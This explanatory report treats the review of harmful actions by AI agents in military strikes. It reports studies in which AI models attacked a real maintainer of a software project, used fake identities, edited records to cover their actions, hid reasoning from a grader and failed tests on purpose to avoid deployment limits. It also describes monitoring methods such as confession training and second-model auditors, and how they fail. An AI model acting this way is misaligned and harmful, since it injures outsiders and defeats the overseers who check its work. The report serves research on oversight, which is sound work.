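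Starting from each edited summary, a model continued its task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, a model was given the same summary and asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was in scope. Each model ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 per model. Completing, attempting or preparing a harmful action against the maintainer counted as an attack.

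After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every continuation. With all 16 clarifications, it attacked in 25 of 25, so its true attack rate at that level is very likely above 88%. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25. That is a large drop, but the true rate could still be from about 3% to 31%.

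Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader set of ten models through 2,250 continuations, and the models kept attacking in 42% of them. When they stopped, they typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer. An agent that behaves this way may also fail to tell anyone about the attack, though the experiment did not test reporting.

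These results are strong evidence against an honest error of fact, because the models had enough information to answer correctly. They don't show that an attacking model considered the harm as it acted, since a separate copy of the model answered the question. The models' reasoning mentioned real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model. Many of the attacks therefore look more like a failure to consider the harm than a decision to cause it.

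The experiment also gave the models conflicting guidance. The edited summary still contained the agent's ranked plan for continuing, so a model had to notice that the clarifications undercut the plan. The instruction not to attack was also in that summary, whereas a real limit on scope would normally come from the developer or user. A model might reasonably give the instruction less authority for that reason, but it's hard to see why it would resolve the conflict by attacking.

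Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated and that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use these assistants just as commonly. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be part of the exercise. The equivalent argument for a strike would be "my commander would not have assigned this target if it were a clinic", which assumes that the commander knew what the agent was supposed to check.

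All of Mythos 5's invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is not a good explanation. The researchers conclude that it probably engaged in motivated reasoning to complete its task.

The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each, to measure how common the attacks were. The next table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main stated reason when it did not.

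| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
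| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack if the obstacles were removed. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because three-quarters of its runs ran out of context before reaching the turn limit. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

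### Why newer models did better

Anthropic and AISI shared transcripts and discussed their findings, then published separate assessments of the incident on the same day. Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", Bot Mutiny reports. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both teams found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or greater awareness of being tested.

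Anthropic had already credited training in September, and its experiment with impossible tasks supports this. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious because the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits they have been given. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion unprompted in only 2% of runs. If a model behaves well because it suspects such a test, its score may not predict its behavior in real work.

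A model that suspects its target is simulated may attack more freely because it expects no victims, while one that suspects researchers are testing its alignment may hold back to give them the result they want. The same exercise can therefore overstate one model's willingness to do harm and understate another's.

Training probably explains some of the improvement and test awareness some of the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Researchers could compare runs in which a model suspects an alignment test with runs in which the same model doesn't, though the runs that arouse suspicion may also be less realistic. A better experiment would make the exercises more realistic until the model suspects a test less often, then check whether it attacks more often.

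Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's output describes the environment as simulated. Models also produce such statements during real work, and OpenAI found them in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If an agent destroys a clinic in an exercise on the grounds that "none of this is real," armed forces have a reason to keep that agent out of operations.

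### Deceiving outsiders and hiding from supervisors

In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 deceived people outside the test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that when someone challenged the agent's actions, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. This doesn't show that the agent would lie to the people running the test. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents it assessed in September.

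The distinction matters especially for a military agent. The law of war permits many deceptions of an enemy, such as decoys and false radio traffic, so developers might train the agent to deceive outsiders. A reporting system still depends on the agent not deceiving its own commanders.

It is also unclear what Mythos 5 believed in the AISI case. Its edits were a cover-up if it knew the maintainer was real, but if it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, fooling that character was part of the exercise. The edits could also mislead an investigator who later relied on the public record, whether or not Mythos 5 had investigators in mind.

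Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, provides a clearer case of hiding from supervision. In one training episode, it reasoned internally about how to disguise its actions from the grader, but left that reasoning out of its scratchpad, the text in which it worked through the task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the episode and adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model. Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved" but did not claim that reckless and deceptive behavior had disappeared.

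In this case the model targeted the system that checked its work, which makes the case closer to version C of the invented strike than anything in the AISI incident. A reviewer who read only the scratchpad would have seen no plan to evade detection. But the evidence presumably comes from readings of internal activity, which are uncertain. The episode also took place in training, so it doesn't show how often a finished model would hide its actions from its users.

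### One episode, several states of mind

The wording of a question can change these findings. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether attacking would harm a real person, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in only three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. GPT-5.5 therefore looks inconsistent when asked about harm but nearly consistent when asked whether the maintainer is real. Reviewers should ask several versions of the question and keep all the answers, because choosing one version afterward would let them choose the verdict.

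Reruns also measure what a model tends to do, which is not always what it did in the original run. When restarted from one point in a run, Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, so the same model with the same history could either stay inside it or not. This rate is enough for deciding whether to withdraw a model, but it is weaker evidence about one past decision. A rerun also starts with the agent's earlier actions in its context, and those may cause some of the behavior researchers are trying to explain.

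The category can also change within an episode. Suppose a faulty queue hides the clinic update at 11:30. The agent notices the update at 13:00 but does not open it, fires at 14:10, reads the update at 18:00, and omits it from a report at 19:00. The episode began as an honest error, continued as avoidance and ended as concealment. If reviewers rerun the agent only from 14:10, they will probably find the avoidance and miss the concealment.

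Experiments should therefore test each decision separately, including the decision about what to report. The next table applies the tests to a strike on a clinic. Its entries describe tendencies, and a capable agent trying to conceal something could imitate the behavior in the honest column.

| Test | Honest error | Avoidance | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make signs of the clinic clearer | Holds fire | Fires until the signs are unmistakable | Fires, because it already knew |
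| State that the clinic is off limits | Holds fire if it had misunderstood the rule | Holds fire at first, then may drift back | Complies while it expects a check |
| Ask for the basis of "no protected sites" | Names a real but mistaken source | Has no source and may withdraw the claim | Names a source that the logs contradict |
| Say that operators won't read the answer | Gives the same answer | Gives much the same answer | Admits more |
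| Read its internal activity | Finds no sign of the clinic | May find unspoken doubt | May find knowledge missing from the report |

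## Who should make the first classification, and from what record

A military unit has hours to decide whether an AI agent's strike needs review, not the weeks that researchers can spend rerunning an agent to learn why it fired. A person or a program has to make that first classification, and the table compares four ways to arrange it.

| Who or what classifies | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
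|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that attacked | An agent that knows what it did wrong and admits it | Skipped steps and doubts that may appear nowhere else | Errors it doesn't recognize or has argued away |
| A fresh copy or a different model | A full record that the agent did not select | Careless or biased readings of the evidence | Mistakes both models make, and facts missing from the record |
| Fixed triggers | Accurate locations, current lists, and estimates made before the strike | Measurable warning signs, whatever the agent believed | Unlisted sites, unseen harm, and anything that takes judgment |
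| A human official using facts from the agent | Time, training and the right facts | Circumstances that nobody wrote a rule for | Whatever the agent left out |

### Training an agent to confess

The agent may have information that no log contains, such as why it left a message unopened. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to train models to disclose such information. After each answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, which lists what a good answer should have done and admits where its own fell short. A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn a second one for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team,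 compares this to an anonymous tip line.

They expect honesty to prevail because it is easier than lying convincingly. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, honesty is the better strategy as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest confessions. It probably will, because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

The team tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. During training, the judge became worse at detecting broken rules in the answers, but the confessions, scored by the same judge, became almost 100% accurate. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which describes a related method, says that the original confessions work rarely missed misbehavior.

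In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. The training made models that had misbehaved much more likely to say which objective they had failed by doing so. The opposite seemed to happen in one test, where models were told they would not be deployed if they scored above 50%, which gave them a reason to fail on purpose. Some admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say they had done so to stay under the limit. If a strike agent admitted leaving an update unopened but didn't say why, its commander would know enough to report the strike but not enough to tell whether the agent had avoided the update or the queue had malfunctioned.

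The method is weaker when a model doesn't know it did wrong. Models failed to confess more often when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. Confession training therefore suits version C of the invented strike best, because that agent knew about the clinic and hid it. It helps less with an agent that misunderstands the law on clinics or has talked itself out of its suspicion. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions people ask but not mention problems nobody thought to ask about.

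The judge also has to be able to check what the agent admits. The judge can use a log to confirm that an update was still unread at 14:10, but has no comparable way to confirm that nine deaths were excessive. If developers use confessions to lower the agent's reward for its missions, they remove the separation between confessions and mission reward that gives the agent an incentive to be honest.

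An agent's classification of its own action should therefore be enough to open a case, but never enough to close one. An admission is fairly good evidence because an agent normally gains little by inventing a violation. A denial is much weaker evidence, especially since models tend to judge their own actions leniently.

### A second model

A fresh copy of the agent doesn't have the history that makes models lenient toward their own actions. The US Department of Defense's instruction on civilian harm, *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), similarly requires human reviewers of an incident to be objective and not to have been directly involved. A fresh copy was not involved in the strike, but it would probably repeat the agent's recognition errors, so a different model is a better choice.

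*Split Personality Training* offers a middle option between having a model confess and having a second model check it. It puts an honest auditor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Training the auditor can't change how the main model does its job, so developers can train the auditor to flag problems as readily as they like. Confession training, by contrast, changes the weights that the model also uses for its ordinary work. The auditor still runs on the same underlying model, though, so it may miss the same problems that model does.

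A second model should also see the agent's step-by-step reasoning, if it was recorded. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor that saw the model's confessions did worse than one that saw the model's reasoning, although confessions helped in some. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, not whether it had done wrong, so they are weak evidence about violations. The agent's justification may persuade reviewers, so they should write down a first classification before they read it.

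### Triggers and the ethical adaptor

A fixed trigger sends an event to review without deciding whether anyone broke the law. One possible trigger comes from the civilian harm instruction, which allows commanders to require an assessment whenever information indicates damage to a Category I no-strike site, such as a hospital. Other triggers could be a death toll well above the forecast, an out-of-date list, or an unread message about the target.

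An early design for an armed robot already contained such a comparison. In 2009, the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam described an "ethical adaptor", which they developed with money from the US Army Research Office, according to Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots*. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) explains how it works. Before firing, the robot estimates the harm to civilians, friendly troops and civilian buildings. Afterward it uses its sensors, intelligence and reports by ground forces to estimate the actual harm. If the actual harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, or if operators criticize the robot, it raises a number called "guilt", though Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing.

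In their simulation, a robotic helicopter bombed an enemy unit and expected no civilian harm. Two civilians died and a nearby building was badly damaged. The robot calculated

guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each death added 1 point. Exceeding the civilian casualties allowed for the target added 50, and exceeding the allowed damage to buildings added 25. The factor of 0.75 reflected a mission of medium importance. All these values were arbitrary placeholders.

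The resulting guilt value was above the limit for guided bombs, so the adaptor switched them off. The helicopter then attacked a second target with missiles and killed more civilians. Its guilt value reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon until an operator overrode it or people reviewed the mission. The guilt value could not fall during a mission. The design also called for the robot to learn new prohibitions from the review, but the team had not built that step.

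The comparison works as a trigger because a large gap between forecast and actual deaths suggests that the robot was wrong about something, such as the building, the people inside or the weapon. It would be a poor verdict because a robot that correctly forecasts killing 40 civilians to destroy an empty shed adds no guilt for them, while a careful robot that sets off explosives nobody could have known about adds a lot. In the invented strike, the adaptor would calculate the same guilt for versions A, B and C because the forecast and the deaths are the same in all three.

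Because the guilt score includes a factor for the mission's importance, overstating that importance could halve the guilt added. The harm in the simulation would have added 77 points on a minor mission and 38.5 on a vital one. Military advantage matters to proportionality, but the reviewer should weigh it, and it should not affect the trigger. Switching to smaller weapons also doesn't help if the robot misidentifies a clinic as a workshop, because it will still attack the clinic, with a missile instead of a bomb.

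The margin also needs to be chosen carefully. Arkin and colleagues give the example of a robot that reacts to any unexpected civilian casualty. Suppose a forecast of two deaths is accurate and is the sum of many small, independent risks. Three or more people will still die in about 32% of such strikes, and this trigger would send all of those strikes to review. Six or more will die in only about 1.7%, and a trigger set at six would still catch the nine deaths in the invented strike.

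### Leaving the decision to a human official

The US directive already gives the decision to a commander or another responsible official. A person can notice things that no trigger covers, such as a warning in the wrong language or a target suggested by the informant's personal rival. But the agent may leave out facts if it writes the record, so a separate program should copy the record directly from the sensors, message servers and target files.

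Officials also need practice, because one who has never reviewed a strike may find it hard to reject a machine's confidently worded summary. The Department of Defense Inspector General noted in May 2026 that most US combatant commands had not recently carried out strikes and had less experienced staff for handling civilian harm. It recommended that the Joint Staff give these commands sample materials, which could include training against cognitive bias.

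The best arrangement combines the four. Fixed triggers open cases automatically, the agent and a second model can add more, and a human official decides what to report. Neither model can remove a case that a trigger has opened.

### What the record should contain

The civilian harm instruction asks for only a few basic facts before an assessment: when and where the incident happened, whether it may have caused harm, and whether US forces may have been responsible. These facts can show that an attack killed civilians, but not whether the attacker ignored a warning. To judge an agent's decision as it stood when it fired, a reviewer needs more:

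- **The no-strike list:** the version the agent had loaded, the newest version in existence, and the time of the agent's last contact with the source.
- **Estimates fixed before the strike:** the probability that the target was there, the probability that a protected site was there, the range of likely deaths, and the expected military advantage.
- **Messages:** everything that had arrived, with arrival and opening times, the full text of unread messages, and any note the agent made about them.
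- **Locations:** the aim point and the measured impact point, each with its margin of error.
- **Sensor data:** the original images from before and after the strike, including those the agent never processed.
- **Times:** when the agent chose the target, when it fired, when it could last have diverted the weapon, and when it learned of the deaths.
- **The agent itself:** the model version, its instructions, and every summary that replaced part of its working record.

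The agent should send a copy of these entries to a computer where it can't edit them. If jamming leaves room for only a tiny message, the agent can send a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of entries. Changing even one digit of the file changes the code, so reviewers can check later that the 85% estimate is the one the agent had at 14:10. The hash can't restore a deleted file, so the agent still has to send the full copy later.

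Sensor data can remain useful for years. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018. Africa Command had acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups supplied new information, the command reexamined the footage with new methods, conducted more interviews, and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. Without the footage, the reviewers would have had much less evidence to check the new information against.

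The same report also shows why reviewers need original entries. Its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured in a strike near Saada, Yemen, in April 2025, while its text reverses the two numbers. The published total of 153 civilian deaths for the year matches the table. Someone probably swapped the figures by mistake, but a reader with only the text would undercount the dead by 21.

### Version B under each arrangement

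In version B, the agent noted that the 11:30 update might concern its target and left it unopened. If the agent classifies the strike itself, the result depends partly on its instructions. If they required it to read every no-strike update before firing, an agent trained to confess could easily admit that it had not. If they required only that it obey the law of war, it would first have to decide whether leaving the message unopened was a violation, and it could find an excuse. Developers should therefore write precautions as steps that can be checked against a log.

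A fresh copy of the agent that receives the full record will read the update and find the clinic. If it receives only what the original agent had read, it has at most the agent's note to go on. A different model has the same problem, because being independent doesn't help a reviewer find a document it wasn't given.

A location trigger catches the strike immediately if it uses the central no-strike register, but misses it if it uses the agent's old copy. A trigger that uses the register would also catch version A, because the lost update reached the register but not the agent. The nine deaths would set off the casualty trigger in both versions, but neither trigger would show why the agent didn't know about the clinic.

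A human official who receives only the agent's facts might read "nine dead, no match on the loaded list" and would have reason to ask about the deaths but not about a clinic. With the full record, the official would see the unopened update, the agent's note about it, and the two hours and forty minutes between the update's arrival and the attack. That is enough to report the strike, and it gives investigators a place to start.

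### Harm that nobody observed

Triggers based on casualties miss deaths that no sensor recorded. This is a serious objection because armed forces often learn about civilian harm from outsiders. All six reports of civilian harm that Africa Command acted on in 2025 came from outside its own forces, two from civil society organizations through its public website and four from open sources. In early 2026, Central Command was assessing 15 incidents in Yemen because of reports from nongovernmental organizations. It had already concluded that three other strikes there probably harmed civilians, but its staff had not visited the sites or interviewed witnesses.

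Some triggers for opening a case should not depend on seeing victims. An outdated list, a skipped check or an impact inside a hospital's outline can open a case even when smoke hides the building. Outside reports should also open cases. Under the civilian harm instruction, reviewers compare these reports with records of military operations, searching a wide enough area and time period to include every operation that might be responsible. A program could make this comparison within seconds.

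Some cases would still go undetected. If an agent follows every step but destroys an unlisted clinic, and nobody outside reports it, no trigger would detect it. A second model and a human official would also miss it because they would use the same incomplete record. Random checks of strikes with no apparent problems could find some of these cases, but only if the checks include new evidence, such as later satellite images or calls to local doctors.

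### Too many cases to review

Triggers can also produce more cases than people can handle. The agent in the earlier example of 1,000 strikes flagged 117 of them. At the pace of the US war with Iran, about 340 targets a day, flagging the same share would produce about 40 cases a day. If each case takes one reviewer two working days, the command would need 80 reviewers working every day.

The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian harm staff make this harder. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commands reduce civilian harm, had nine people left by the end of fiscal 2025, according to the Department of War's *DoW 2025 CP CoE Annual Report* (2026). An official at one combatant command told the inspector general that the command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025.

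A quick first look would reduce the number of reviewers needed. Suppose a reviewer takes 15 minutes per case and can close three out of four, for example because a sensor gave the wrong coordinates. A first look at 40 cases a day would take ten hours, and the ten remaining cases would take 20 working days, so about 21 people could do the work of 80. The civilian harm instruction already provides for a short initial review before a full assessment. It also allows one assessment to cover several connected operations, so 12 strikes made while the same link was down could be treated as one case.

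If a command still can't keep up, it can attack fewer targets. To enforce this, a military could suspend an agent's permission to fire when, say, 20 of its cases are waiting for review, much as Arkin and colleagues' adaptor disabled the robot's weapons until people had reviewed the mission. Commanders might then close cases hastily to get the agent back, so someone outside the command should recheck a random sample of them.
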